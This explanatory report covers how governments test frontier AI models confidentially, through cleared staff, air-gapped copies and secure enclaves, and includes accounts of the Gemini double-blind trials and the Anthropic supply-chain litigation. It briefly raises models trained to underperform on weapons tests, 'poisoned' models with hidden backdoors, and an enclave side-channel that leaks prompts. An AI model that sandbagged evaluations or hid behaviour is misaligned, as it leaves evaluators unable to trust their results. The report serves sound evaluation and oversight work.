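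No first-hand description of a working test interface for cleared staff only is public. NIST's publications about CAISI's agreements leave open whether any classified testing happens through one. In the published accounts of government testing, developers and governments work together much more openly. Britain's AI Security Institute reported that Anthropic and OpenAI gave it in-depth access to their models, including non-public tools and details of their safeguards. OpenAI described working with the institute and CAISI to test its safeguards against biological misuse. Because both sides share findings in projects like these, the accounts are a poor guide to how anyone would handle a classified question.

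### How a company gets cleared staff

An American company cannot apply on its own for permission to handle classified information. A government agency, or a contractor that already has permission, must sponsor it for work that requires access. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency then examines the company on behalf of the Pentagon and many civilian agencies. It looks at who owns and controls the company, including any foreign investors. Some senior managers need clearances, and the company must appoint a security officer and run a programme to detect employees who might leak secrets.

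The company then nominates the employees who need access. They fill in a long questionnaire about matters such as foreign contacts, finances and past addresses. Investigators check the answers, and officials decide whether to grant the clearance. This can take months. Normally only American citizens can get a clearance, which excludes many of the engineers who know the models best.

Premises and computers need their own approval. For ordinary paperwork, a secure computer in a locked room with controlled entry may be enough. But a leading AI model runs on racks of specialised processors in a data centre, so the government has to approve those machines and the connection to them.

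A security clearance from one part of government doesn't give access to all secret information. The Energy Department has its own clearances for information about nuclear weapons design, so an engineer with a Pentagon clearance might not be allowed to maintain an interface that carries nuclear questions. When a British tester uses an American company's servers, its questions may be secret under British rules, and British officials would have to agree to share them with cleared Americans.

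Even people with the right clearance may see a secret only if they need it for their work, a condition known as "need to know". In the cyber test, an engineer who restarts a failed server doesn't need to read about the flaw, but a colleague investigating why the model's commands never reached the simulated control system might have to read part of the session. A well-designed interface would show the engineer an error code and the colleague only the relevant lines, and would record what the colleague opened.

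AI companies already apply this principle to their own secrets. OpenAI restricts access to its training environments and most valuable algorithms to employees who need it. A developer could use the same controls to separate the staff who run a government interface from those who train its models.

### Why the employer still matters

A cleared engineer has a legal duty to the government but is paid by the developer. They may own shares in the company, which could lose value if a test goes badly and delays a release. The law forbids them from telling a manager about the secret flaw, but it is less likely to stop them from remarking that the next model could use more practice with industrial equipment. That remark would help the developer tune the model to the test, even if it contained no classified facts.

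Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who work for several AI companies could accidentally carry know-how from one to another. An engineer who moved from working on a government interface to a training team could likewise accidentally pass on what they had learned about the tests. The developer could keep the two jobs separate and make people wait before switching, but the government would have to rely largely on the developer to enforce these rules.

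An outside organisation could employ the cleared staff instead. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that federally funded research and development centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and technical staff, and they do not depend on money from AI developers. The proposal covers only who assesses models, but the centres' staff could perhaps run the servers too. The developer would then have to let outsiders administer machines that held its weights, and it may object to that even more than to showing the weights to officials.

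### OpenAI's agreement with the Department of War

OpenAI has a published arrangement that involves cleared employees, but it covers the use of models, not testing. In February 2026 the company agreed to provide its models in classified environments to the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI promises that cleared engineers will help the government and that cleared safety researchers will be "in the loop".

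Here the cleared staff are involved so that OpenAI can check whether the department is using its models for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons or to make certain high-stakes decisions automatically. For the same reason, OpenAI runs the models in the cloud, controls the safety filters and can update them. It can end the contract if the department breaks the terms.

This would be a bad fit for a secret test, because testers often need models without safeguards and OpenAI says it is not giving the department any. In a March update, OpenAI added that the department's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the services without a new agreement, so a classified NSA test of an OpenAI model would presumably need separate terms.

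The agreement also shows why a clearance alone doesn't determine what the developer will see. Cleared employees could read every session for signs of misuse, or they could only keep the machines running. A testing agreement would have to specify their role and what they may report to colleagues without clearances.

### The access terms of Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026, giving officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to covered frontier models. Access can last for up to 30 days before the model's planned release to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The 30 days may therefore end well before the public can use the model. The order does not authorise any mandatory licence or approval for releasing a model.

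The order makes government access subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. These seem meant mainly to protect the developer, since they are conditions on what the government receives. The order also makes the process for measuring models' hacking abilities classified, but it has no rule on whether a developer may log the tests or which of its employees may read them.

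Law firms have described the promised access differently. Wilson Sonsini wrote that the order gives the government a pre-release copy of the model. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* treats the handling of the weights as something developers and officials still have to negotiate. The order's wording fits WilmerHale's reading better, because it mentions only "access", which could mean an account on the developer's servers.

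Earlier drafts reportedly allowed 90 days, according to Wilson Sonsini. With only 30 days, a developer could switch on zero retention or create a separate account, but it could hardly get a company and its engineers cleared. An interface restricted to cleared staff would therefore have to be ready before the review began.

### The unpublished August framework

On August 4, officials reviewed the resulting framework with leading AI companies at the White House, but they did not publish it. Public information about it comes from people who were briefed. Axios' *Scoop* reported that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the 30-day review. The models would be stored in high-security environments, and detailed logs of who accessed them would be required.

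Axios did not report whose employees these were, and no public source makes it clear. Nolan thought the wording seemed to suggest the developer's own staff, who would then have less use of their new model while the government examined it. That limit would address a known worry about companies using powerful models internally before anyone outside has checked them. But the order had already called for protection against insider risk as a condition of government access, so the framework might instead limit which officials can use a model, or it might apply to both groups.

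It is also unclear whether the high-security environments belong to the government or the developers. If they belong to the developers, officials allowed to read the access logs could see whether anyone at the company had opened the model during the cyber test. But the limits that Axios described apply to the model, so an engineer barred from using it might still be able to read the test in the server's logs.

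## Testing inside government networks

Government testers can avoid the developer's servers by running a copy of the model on a network the government controls. The developer then receives no requests to log. In the cyber test on a power company's control system, the model, the simulated equipment and the description of the secret flaw could all sit on one network that the developer's staff cannot reach. But whoever administers the machines may be able to read the test and copy the weights.

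### How a model gets in and what comes out

Classified networks carry secret information and admit only cleared users. Some are air-gapped, meaning they have no connection to the internet. Neither companies nor agencies have published how they move a leading model onto an air-gapped network or who controls access to it, but some of the steps can be inferred from what a model needs to run.

The weights are fairly easy to move. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would fill about a terabyte, which fits on a portable disk. The developer would probably encrypt the disk. Government staff could compute a hash, a short fingerprint of the file, and compare it with the developer's to check that nobody had altered the file on the way. A matching hash would not show that the file is the model the developer plans to sell.

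The network also needs serving software, which loads the weights onto the processors, takes in requests and returns answers. The developer may also supply standing instructions, which the software adds to every conversation, and filters. Two copies with identical weights can behave differently if any of these other components differ, so testers would have to record the version of every component.

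Someone must hold the key that decrypts the model's weights. If officials hold it, they can restart the model whenever they like, but they could also copy the model to another machine. A developer that kept the key could make copying harder, but it could stop a test by refusing to unlock the model after a restart. Anthropic says it cannot shut down its models on the Department of War's systems. If so, those models presumably don't need a key from the company while they run.

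The fullest public description of how updates work is in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued in a lawsuit between Anthropic and the department. The description covers Claude Gov, the versions of Anthropic's Claude models made for national security agencies. Anthropic updates a deployed model by training a new one that completely replaces it, because it cannot patch the model as it would ordinary software. Before anyone uses the new model for real work, cloud providers and the department test it with prompts that resemble real tasks and compare its behaviour with baselines and with people's responses. Anthropic doesn't run or supervise this testing, and only responds to the department's feedback and requests.

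Results have to leave the network by a separate route. Before a file moves from a secret network to an ordinary one, an official normally has to confirm that it contains nothing secret. After the cyber test, officials might give the developer a score and a one-sentence finding that the model could attack industrial equipment, but no transcript. They could tell a cleared employee more, but the employee couldn't repeat the secret parts to the engineers who would have to fix the problem.

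### Who runs the machines

An agency can run the model on its own machines in its own building, with its own administrators looking after the hardware, so no company needs to see the test. But the agency has to buy the processors and find people who can operate a large model, and the developer has to give officials the model's weights.

Many agencies instead rent space in a commercial cloud's classified region, a group of data centres that a company such as Amazon or Microsoft runs for government customers, apart from its public service. The cloud company's cleared employees normally maintain the machines, so some of them could in principle read what is in memory. Even when they don't work for the developer, their employer may own a stake in it. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) names Google and Amazon's cloud business as the only publicly held companies that own 10% or more of Anthropic.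 If officials tested Claude in Amazon's classified region, they would keep the questions from Anthropic but put them on a large shareholder's computers. If they tested a Microsoft model in Microsoft's region, the developer itself would run the computers.

Using a model through a contractor's platform adds another company, whose software may handle each request before the model does. Palantir, for example, which sells data-analysis software to the military and intelligence agencies, joined Anthropic and Amazon in November 2024 in offering Claude to those agencies. The Department of War has used Claude Gov through partner platforms since March 2025. To keep test questions from everyone outside government, a tester would have to ask what the contractor and the cloud company each store and which of their employees can open it.

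### Microsoft's service for intelligence agencies

In May 2024, Microsoft put a model based on OpenAI's GPT-4 on an air-gapped cloud for American intelligence agencies. *Microsoft reveals AI that lives away from the internet for spies* (Manson, 2024) cites a Microsoft executive as saying this was the first major language model to run fully separated from the internet. The project took 18 months and included overhauling an AI supercomputer in Iowa. About 10,000 people could in theory use the service.

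The model was static, meaning it could read files but did not learn from them. William Chappell, the Microsoft technology chief responsible, said the government didn't want the model to learn from users' questions and then reveal them. The air gap also protects testers, because their questions cannot enter the training data of a new model the developer trains elsewhere unless someone carries them out of the network.

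Microsoft built the service for analysing secret documents, not for testing models, and it still needed accreditation from the intelligence agencies when it went live. But the service showed that a cloud company could run another developer's model on a network that only the government could use. Anthropic's models followed, and by February 2026 the company described Claude as "extensively deployed" across the department and other national security agencies, for work that included intelligence analysis and cyber operations.

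### The nuclear test of 2024

The best-known secret test of a model began in April 2024, when the NNSA, the US nuclear weapons agency, started trying to get Claude 3 Sonnet to reveal information that could help someone make a nuclear weapon. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* revealed the project that November. By then, the pilot had been extended to a newer model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and was due to run until February 2025. The testing took place in a top secret environment, and Anthropic used its partnership with Amazon's cloud business to prepare the model for government use.

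Anthropic believed this was the first time anyone had used a frontier model in a top secret environment. That is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's announcement six months earlier, unless Anthropic did not count a service that had been waiting for accreditation.

Anthropic learned at least some of the results, because it told Axios it planned to share its findings with scientific laboratories and other organisations so they could run their own tests. It did not make the findings public, citing their sensitivity. Neither Anthropic nor the NNSA has said whether the company saw the questions, the model's answers or only the NNSA's conclusions.

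The results may have reached Anthropic as general warnings, like the list the NNSA later wrote for the company's nuclear classifier. Anthropic could learn from such warnings which subjects needed stronger safeguards, but they would be less help in finding out why the model had given a particular answer.

In February 2026, President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The NNSA then told its teams to pause work that used the company's models, and it sent Anthropic stop-work orders. In August, the California court held that the Energy Department, the NNSA's parent, had acted unlawfully in ending its use of Anthropic's products. It is not publicly known whether the paused work included secret tests.

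### The NSA's access to models in 2026

The NSA wants access to every model, and could get it through a service that the developer hosts or through its own copy of each model. ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba* also mentions the possibility of using a model to test the security of classified networks. The NSA could do this with either kind of access, but the choice would determine whether the developer could read the results.

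The agency doesn't need anyone's permission to test a model whose weights are freely available online. It can download the weights and copy them onto its own network without the developer knowing. In August the White House told developers that these models would be outside the voluntary testing programme.

Anthropic tightly restricts who can use its Mythos models. In April 2026 two people told Axios that the NSA was using Mythos Preview, which was then available to around 40 organisations. The Pentagon, which oversees the NSA, had already labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk". It was unclear what the NSA was doing with the model, but most other users were using it to look for security flaws in their own systems.

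Two accounts of a Mythos test on classified government systems emerged in June. In the Associated Press' *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, an unnamed official said that Anthropic and intelligence agencies had run the test together. The model had found certain flaws within hours, the official said, but this didn't mean it had been able to exploit them in that time. Senator Mark Warner had gone further at a hearing on June 11, saying the tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours, a claim he attributed to General Joshua Rudd, the head of the NSA. The agency declined to comment, so the stronger claim rests on Warner's second-hand account.

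A test like this produces a list of weaknesses in secret networks. If the requests had gone through Anthropic's ordinary servers, the list could have ended up in the company's logs. Neither the official nor Warner said publicly where the model had run or whether Anthropic's staff had seen the results.

*Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on June 23 that some of the agency could no longer use the newer Mythos model. This doesn't show where the model had been running, because Anthropic could have cut off a service on its own servers or officials could have removed a copy from theirs.

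By December, the NSA seemed to be more deeply involved than officials had acknowledged. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them down. It also reports that the administration had rejected or pulled back several models, and describes the NSA as the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the strongest ones by attacking them. It is still not public whether the NSA runs these tests on its own machines.

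### What a developer can see or change after delivery

A central question in Anthropic's lawsuits over the "supply chain risk" label was whether a developer can watch or control a model on a classified network. Anthropic's evidence came mainly from Thiyagu Ramasamy, its head of public sector. The government's came from Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with the company. He wrote a risk memo on March 2, 2026, and two declarations later that month. The California court set out both accounts.

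| Question | Anthropic's account | The government's account |
|---|---|---|
| Can the company read what users type? | No. It also cannot see the risk scores that a monitoring tool gives each prompt. | The memo warned that the model might contain "backdoors" but did not explain how they would work. |
| Can it change a model already in use? | No. The model is static until a new one replaces it. | The memo warned that Anthropic could alter the model during a military operation. Michael's second declaration dropped this claim. |
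| Can it switch the model off? | No. | Michael's first declaration called it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic would alter the model or shut it off. His second discussed only the risk from updates. |
| Could it hide something in the next version? | It can influence a model before delivery, but the government tests and approves every version. | Yes. The government's main argument became that Anthropic might deliver a "poisoned" model. |

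Anthropic said that it could not interfere, a position that Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) summed up as having no "kill switch". The company had an obvious interest in saying so, but the government did not rebut Ramasamy's evidence, and its lawyers even relied on his description of how the department tests new models. They wrote in their final arguments that real-time access to a deployed model was not the department's "true concern". In August, the California court concluded that Anthropic "undisputedly" had no such access.

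A month later, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for the government under a different law. The majority relied on the restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude before delivery, which had more than once stopped the model from doing something a government user asked for. The court counted this training as "manipulating" the product, whatever Anthropic's motive, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. It did not need to find that Anthropic could access a deployed model, a claim the government had by then abandoned, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

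One of the three judges, Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissented. She argued that Congress wrote the law to stop threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not to punish an American company for openly building in safety restrictions, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

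The two courts disagreed about the law, but neither found that Anthropic could read or change a deployed model. This is fairly good evidence that a developer can deliver a model to a classified network and then be unable to see how officials use it. It is weaker evidence about any particular test, because the cases concerned Claude Gov on the department's systems, and a testing agreement might give the developer a larger role. A tester cannot assume that a classified environment keeps the developer out. OpenAI's agreement with the same department also covers classified work, yet OpenAI controls the safety filters and its employees with security clearances are involved.

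The government's remaining worry, about hidden restrictions, also applies to secret tests. At a hearing in May, Justice Department lawyer Sharon Swingle said Anthropic's software might contain restrictions "that the government isn't aware of", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. A developer could likewise train a model to do badly on weapons questions before handing it over. Officials might detect this by asking the questions in many different ways, but no number of prompts can prove that a model has no hidden behaviour. The California court noted that the government had conceded Anthropic's technology was no riskier in this respect than any other "black box" model.

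### What a government copy costs

Delivering a copy gives thieves a second place to steal the weights from, which adds some risk even if the copy is well guarded. If the chance of a theft in a given year is 5% at the developer and 1% at the agency, and the two are independent, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − (0.95 × 0.99), or about 6%. An air-gapped network may well be harder to break into than a company. VandeHei reported that intelligence officials worry China could steal AI companies' work on breaking encryption, and he pointed out that the companies handle their own security. But the developer may be unable to investigate a breach on a network its staff cannot enter.

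Running the model is much harder than storing it. An agency would need at least five processors with 200 gigabytes of memory each just to load the trillion-weight model described above, and more to hold the text the model was working on. Long tests in which the model uses a computer for hours may need many sessions at once. CAISI is already short of computing power. Microsoft spent 18 months preparing, and the June executive order allows at most 30 days of early access, so an agency would probably need its hardware in place well before a new model arrived.

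Delays can also make the results less useful. When the public learned of the NNSA's test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had been out for about five months and the pilot had about three months left. The pilot's findings could help Anthropic improve later safeguards, but they came too late to affect that model's release. If officials received a model before its release, the developer might keep training it while they tested their copy. The officials would then need the finished version and might have to repeat part of the test.

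Even a current copy may not behave like the public model. Anthropic trains Claude Gov to work with classified material that ordinary versions of Claude may refuse to handle. In 2025 a commercial version refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, until Anthropic and its partners dealt with the problem. A test of Claude Gov would therefore be a poor guide to what the public version refuses, though fewer refusals could make it easier to measure what the model knows. Testers could ask both models the same harmless questions and compare the answers. A large difference would be a warning, but similar answers would not show that the two models treat dangerous questions alike.

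A model on an air-gapped network also cannot search the web, download software or query another company's service, all of which an ordinary user might let it do. Testing it without these tools could make it look less dangerous than it is. Officials can copy web pages and software onto the network beforehand, but they have to guess what the model will need. In the cyber test, a real attacker could have the model look up the control system's manuals online, while the testers would have to find the right manuals and load them before the session began. If another AI model marks the answers, officials have to bring that model onto the network as well.

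## Testing inside a secure enclave

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that neither side can look inside while the test runs. Holding the questions and the weights there together is meant to solve the mutual privacy problem.

Businesses that rent computers from a cloud company also use enclaves. The cloud company could in theory copy a customer's data, or run a different program from the one requested and send back false results. Trask and colleagues explain in *Double Blind Evals* that an enclave is supposed to prevent both unless the cloud company and the chipmaker collude. A customer who thinks collusion unlikely can therefore use the machine without trusting its owner.

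### How an enclave shows what it is running

During manufacturing, Intel and AMD, which make the main processors in most servers, burn secret numbers into each chip that supports secure enclaves. The chip uses these numbers to derive a private key for signing messages. The manufacturer publishes certificates for the matching public keys, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. Anyone who extracted the secret numbers could forge the chip's signature.

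When an enclave starts, the chip creates a separate key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in main memory. No software can read this key, and the chip destroys it when the enclave stops. An engineer who copied the machine's memory would get encrypted data. Programs inside the enclave also encrypt whatever they write to disk.

Large models do most of their calculations on graphics processors (GPUs), so the protection has to cover those chips too. NVIDIA's H100 was the first GPU to offer it. The H100 and the main processor encrypt the data they exchange, but the H100 does not encrypt its own memory, according to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025). *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) points out that NVIDIA doesn't promise to protect that memory from an attacker who opens up the chip. The GPU also relies on the enclave in the main processor, which holds all the sensitive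 data before the GPU does and controls the GPU's settings. A flaw in Intel's or AMD's enclave could therefore expose a test even if NVIDIA's part worked perfectly.

Encrypting the memory would be no use if a program inside the enclave sent the questions to the developer, so the tester needs to know exactly which software is running. As the enclave starts, each layer of software computes a hash of the next layer before handing over control. This chain runs from the firmware, the most basic software, through the operating system to the program that runs the test. The chip then produces the attestation, a report of all the hashes signed with its private key. Changing one line of the operating system would change its hash.

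However, a tester can't tell from a hash what a program does. The tester also needs the source code, which people can read, and proof that the running program came from it. Reproducible builds provide this proof. A build turns source code into a working program, and it is reproducible if anyone who repeats it gets exactly the same file, and so the same hash. Testers can repeat the build themselves or ask an expert to do it. If even one honest expert gets a hash that differs from the enclave's, the tester knows the enclave is running a different program.

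Whoever reads the source code has to look for ways into and out of the enclave. For example, an enclave's operating system should have no working keyboard, screen or remote login, because an administrator who could log in might change the software after the chip had signed the report.

An attacker might also save a genuine report and reuse it later, when different software is running. To prevent this, the tester sends a new random number with each request, and the chip includes the number in the report it signs. The report also contains a public key that the enclave created when it started. The tester uses this key to set up an encrypted connection that only that enclave can read.

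The tester's software then checks the signature, the random number and every hash, and sends the questions only if everything matches. The developer makes the same checks before sending the weights, so neither side has to rely on the other's result.

Both still have to trust the manufacturer. Intel and AMD do not publish the source code of their chips' lowest-level firmware, so outsiders can't rebuild it. The attestation does show the firmware's version, so a tester can refuse a machine that lacks recent security fixes. Trask and colleagues add that this firmware is the same for every customer, so a cloud company could not use it to single out one tester.

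### How two parties share an enclave

In a standard example from cryptography, two millionaires want to know which of them is richer without revealing their bank balances. They could write a short program that compares two numbers, outputs which is larger and then deletes both, and run it in an enclave. Once each had read the program and checked the attestation, they could safely send their balances to the enclave.

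A model test is harder to arrange because the programs themselves contain secrets. The developer's code shows how the model is built, and the tester's code may show how the tester marks the answers. OpenMined, the nonprofit that works with CAISI, has developed open-source software called PySyft for this situation. In the cyber test on a power company's control system, the procedure would go roughly like this:

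1. The developer and the tester agree to run the test, and one of them rents a machine with an enclave. Whoever rents it can switch the enclave off but gets no other special powers.
2. Both check the attestation.
3. Each can supply a mock version of what it is hiding. The tester might provide a task about an invented flaw in an invented control system, and the developer might provide a dummy model that accepts requests in the same format. Each side can then write code that will work with the other's real files.
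4. Both upload their real files and their code, with the secret parts of the code blacked out.
5. Each side reviews the other's code, and the enclave runs nothing until both have approved.
6. The enclave runs the test and sends the results to one side or both, as they agreed beforehand.
7. The enclave shuts down and deletes what it held.

The blacked-out code in step 4 is a problem because nobody should approve a program they cannot read. Trask and colleagues' solution is to check which operations the hidden lines use. Even a secret model consists of elementary operations that are not secret, such as adding two tables of numbers, and developers usually take these from public software libraries. The two sides can agree on a list of operations that cannot send data anywhere, and a program confirms that the hidden lines use nothing else. The tester doesn't learn how the model works but knows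 that the hidden lines cannot pass the questions to the developer. The tester can hide parts of the marking code in the same way.

The results still have to leave the enclave, so the developer has to check that the visible code releases only answers or scores, and not, say, part of the weights. The list also can't show whether the developer has trained the model to do badly on weapons questions.

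### The 2024 pilot

In 2024 OpenMined tried an early version of this procedure with staff from AISI and Anthropic, using no secret material. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that the test used GPT-2, an old and freely available language model, in place of one of Anthropic's own models. Five rows of a public biology dataset called CAMEL-bio replaced AISI's confidential questions.

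AISI and Anthropic each set up a server to hold their own files and mock versions of them. The enclave was on Microsoft's cloud, on a machine with an AMD processor and an H100 GPU, so neither organisation ran the computer that received both sets of files. A researcher wrote the test using the mock versions and submitted it with rules on how the enclave could use the real ones. Both organisations reviewed and signed the code. Their servers then sent the model and questions to the enclave over encrypted connections, and only the researcher who had started the test received the results.

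The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds, or about 4% of the total. People spent the rest of the time preparing and approving the test. That time would probably not grow in proportion to the number of questions, because the reviewers approved the code and did not read each question. But they would be more careful with real secrets, and lawyers would have to agree terms first. Two years later, *Double Blind Evals* still named legal agreements and code review as the main obstacle.

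The pilot exposed some information that a real test would have to hide. Beers and Toner note that Anthropic could read the code AISI used to put the questions to the model. The researcher could also see the model's whole architecture, which didn't matter for GPT-2 because its architecture is public.

Participants also found the process showed them too much technical detail. They wanted something like the padlock that web browsers display for a secure connection, and Trask and colleagues have since made this a long-term goal. A padlock would make enclaves easier to use, but it could hide details that a government tester should know, such as who had checked the attestation.

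### Linking a result to a model

The pilot did not resolve how people could later tell that a test result came from the model they were using. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to prove that it did.

In this design, the enclave computes hashes of the weights, the test code and the questions. It then signs a statement that links these hashes to the score, and the statement goes into a public log. The developer later serves its customers from an enclave too. Before answering, that enclave compares the hash of its model with the one in the log and stops if they differ. Each answer comes with a signed statement that the tested model produced it. Nobody has to reveal the weights or the questions, because a hash doesn't disclose the contents of the file it was computed from.

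This would let a government tester verify which version of the model it is testing, which an ordinary API does not. But the developer would have to run its public service in enclaves, a much bigger commitment than using one for a single test. The hash also changes whenever the developer adjusts the model, so even a harmless update would require a new test or an argument that the old result still applied.

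Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's enclaves, which at the time used ordinary processors, not GPUs. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, on 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks. They had to store each weight with less precision to fit the model into the enclave's memory.

| | Compressed model in the enclave | Compressed model on the same number of processor cores, no enclave | Uncompressed model on a GPU, no enclave |
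|---|---|---|---|
| Speed (tokens, or word pieces, per second) | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost of 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Accuracy on a general knowledge test | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

Most of the extra cost came from using ordinary processors, which made the test about 22 times as expensive as on a GPU. The enclave roughly doubled the cost again because it needed a larger machine. Schnabl and colleagues expected an enclave with a GPU to reduce the overhead to as little as five times. Trask and colleagues cite NVIDIA's figure of a less than 5% slowdown for the H100, which they did not measure in their own trials.

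The accuracy figures are a greater concern for a test of dangerous abilities. The compressed model in the enclave scored 7.5 percentage points lower than the uncompressed one on the GPU, so a tester who could examine only the compressed model might underestimate the original's abilities. The enclave can certify that one model is a compressed version of the other, but not that they are equally capable.

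Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on enclaves from several manufacturers, so that people who distrust one manufacturer can rely on another's attestation. This makes the score harder to fake, but each enclave needs its own copy of the questions and the weights, so a flaw in any one of them could leak both.

### CAISI's agreement with OpenMined

CAISI and OpenMined will use PySyft under the research agreement that NIST announced on March 27, 2026. National security may be one reason for keeping material confidential, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026).

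NIST expects the research to inform voluntary standards for measuring AI systems, and its examples are AI's effects on productivity and the workforce. Such a study might use a company's private records, which are sensitive but not classified. The announcement doesn't mention weapons or hacking tests. So the agreement shows that CAISI is interested in the method, but it is only weak evidence that CAISI plans to run its most secret tests in enclaves.

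### The Gemini trials of 2026

On August 27, 2026, Google announced a test that *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) called the first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class model. Double-blind means that the developer doesn't see the questions and the tester doesn't see the model's weights.

The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller models, which customers could already use. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested it separately. The trial with AVERI ran on Google's cloud, on a machine with a single H100 GPU and an Intel processor that used TDX, Intel's enclave technology.

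AVERI's prompts came from AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry group MLCommons that tests how models respond to hazardous requests. MLCommons had kept these prompts in reserve, and no model had ever processed them. They covered chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, as well as cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. The suppliers who wrote them had signed strict nondisclosure agreements, and MLCommons had not shared them widely even with the working groups that designed the benchmark.

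AVERI encrypted the prompts before sending them and decrypted the answers. Its own staff judged the answers, so Google did not need to see them. Singapore's institute used its own private prompts to try to get the model to produce content that would be harmful in Singapore. Google could not see either organisation's prompts or the model's responses, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

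Neither *Double Blind Evals* nor Google's announcement gives any scores or compares the model's answers in the enclave with its answers through Google's ordinary service. Such a comparison, using prompts that didn't need to be secret, would have shown whether moving the model into an enclave changed its behaviour.

The trials went well beyond the 2024 pilot because both sides had real secrets to protect. But Google took less risk than "double-blind" may suggest, because the weights stayed on its own cloud and it didn't have to trust another company's computers with them. OpenAI or Anthropic, which rent much of their computing power, might find it harder to agree if a government asked them to put an unreleased model in an enclave that someone else had set up.

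### Google's several roles

Trask and colleagues disclose that the participants in the trial with AVERI could not carry out all the checks the method requires.

| Check | How it should work | What happened in the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the code | The tester reads the developer's code or confirms that any hidden parts use only approved operations. | Some of Google's code used its own private operations, so AVERI could not check all of it. Google told AVERI, which accepted this. |
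| Rebuilding the software | Anyone can rebuild the software from its source and get the same hash. | Google published the operating system's source code and expected hashes, and outsiders validated the build process. But each build needs a private signing key, so outsiders could not repeat it exactly. |
| Verifying the attestation | Each side checks the chip's report for itself. | The participants relied on Google's services to sign and verify the report. |

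Google could have rewritten its code to use only public operations, but Trask and colleagues judged that this would take too much engineering work for the project. A government tester would probably have the same problem with other developers, because much of the code that makes leading models run quickly is private.

Each gap might be tolerable if an unrelated company ran the cloud. The usual argument for enclaves assumes that the cloud company has little reason to collude with anyone to read its customers' data. But Google both developed the model and ran the cloud, so it would not have needed another cloud provider's help to read the prompts AVERI was hiding from it.

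A dishonest Google might not have needed Intel's help to see the prompts. Even if Intel's chip had correctly reported that the wrong software was running, AVERI relied on Google's services to verify that report, so Google could in principle have told AVERI that all was well. AVERI also could not rule out that a hidden line in the unread code passed the prompts on. The rest of the setup might still have blocked this, but Google had supplied much of that too.

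There is no evidence that Google did any of this, and it had little reason to. The prompts would have been of limited use for improving a small model already on sale, and being caught would have embarrassed a company that was promoting the technology. A developer would have much more to gain from knowing the questions in a classified test of an unreleased model. *Double Blind Evals*, which reported on the trial, has 30 authors. Half give Google as an affiliation, and most of the rest come from other organisations that took part.

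Trask and colleagues say future work will address the gaps. The simplest improvement would be for the tester to verify the chip's report with its own software. Another would be to use a cloud company with no connection to the developer, as the 2024 pilot did when it ran a test involving Anthropic and AISI on Microsoft's cloud. This is getting harder to arrange because Google and Amazon both own large stakes in Anthropic, and Microsoft has a stake in OpenAI. Google also designs its own AI chips. If it used those instead of NVIDIA's to test its own model on its own cloud, it would be the developer, the cloud company and one of the chipmakers.

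A neutral organisation or the government could host the enclave instead. If the government hosted it, the developer would be the one relying on the enclave to keep the government out.

### Known weaknesses

Even if nobody colludes, the enclave itself may have flaws, and researchers have found serious ones in both Intel's and AMD's versions.

A secure enclave can fail to keep test prompts secret from whoever runs the machine. A model's software first splits a prompt into tokens and looks up each one in memory. *TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, 2026) showed that the machine's operator can work out the prompt by observing which parts of memory the software uses, even though the memory is encrypted. The attack works on Intel's TDX, the technology in the Gemini trial, and all three Intel processors that the researchers tried were vulnerable. It requires no physical access to the machine,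 and GPU protection doesn't help because the main processor looks up the tokens before the GPU starts work.

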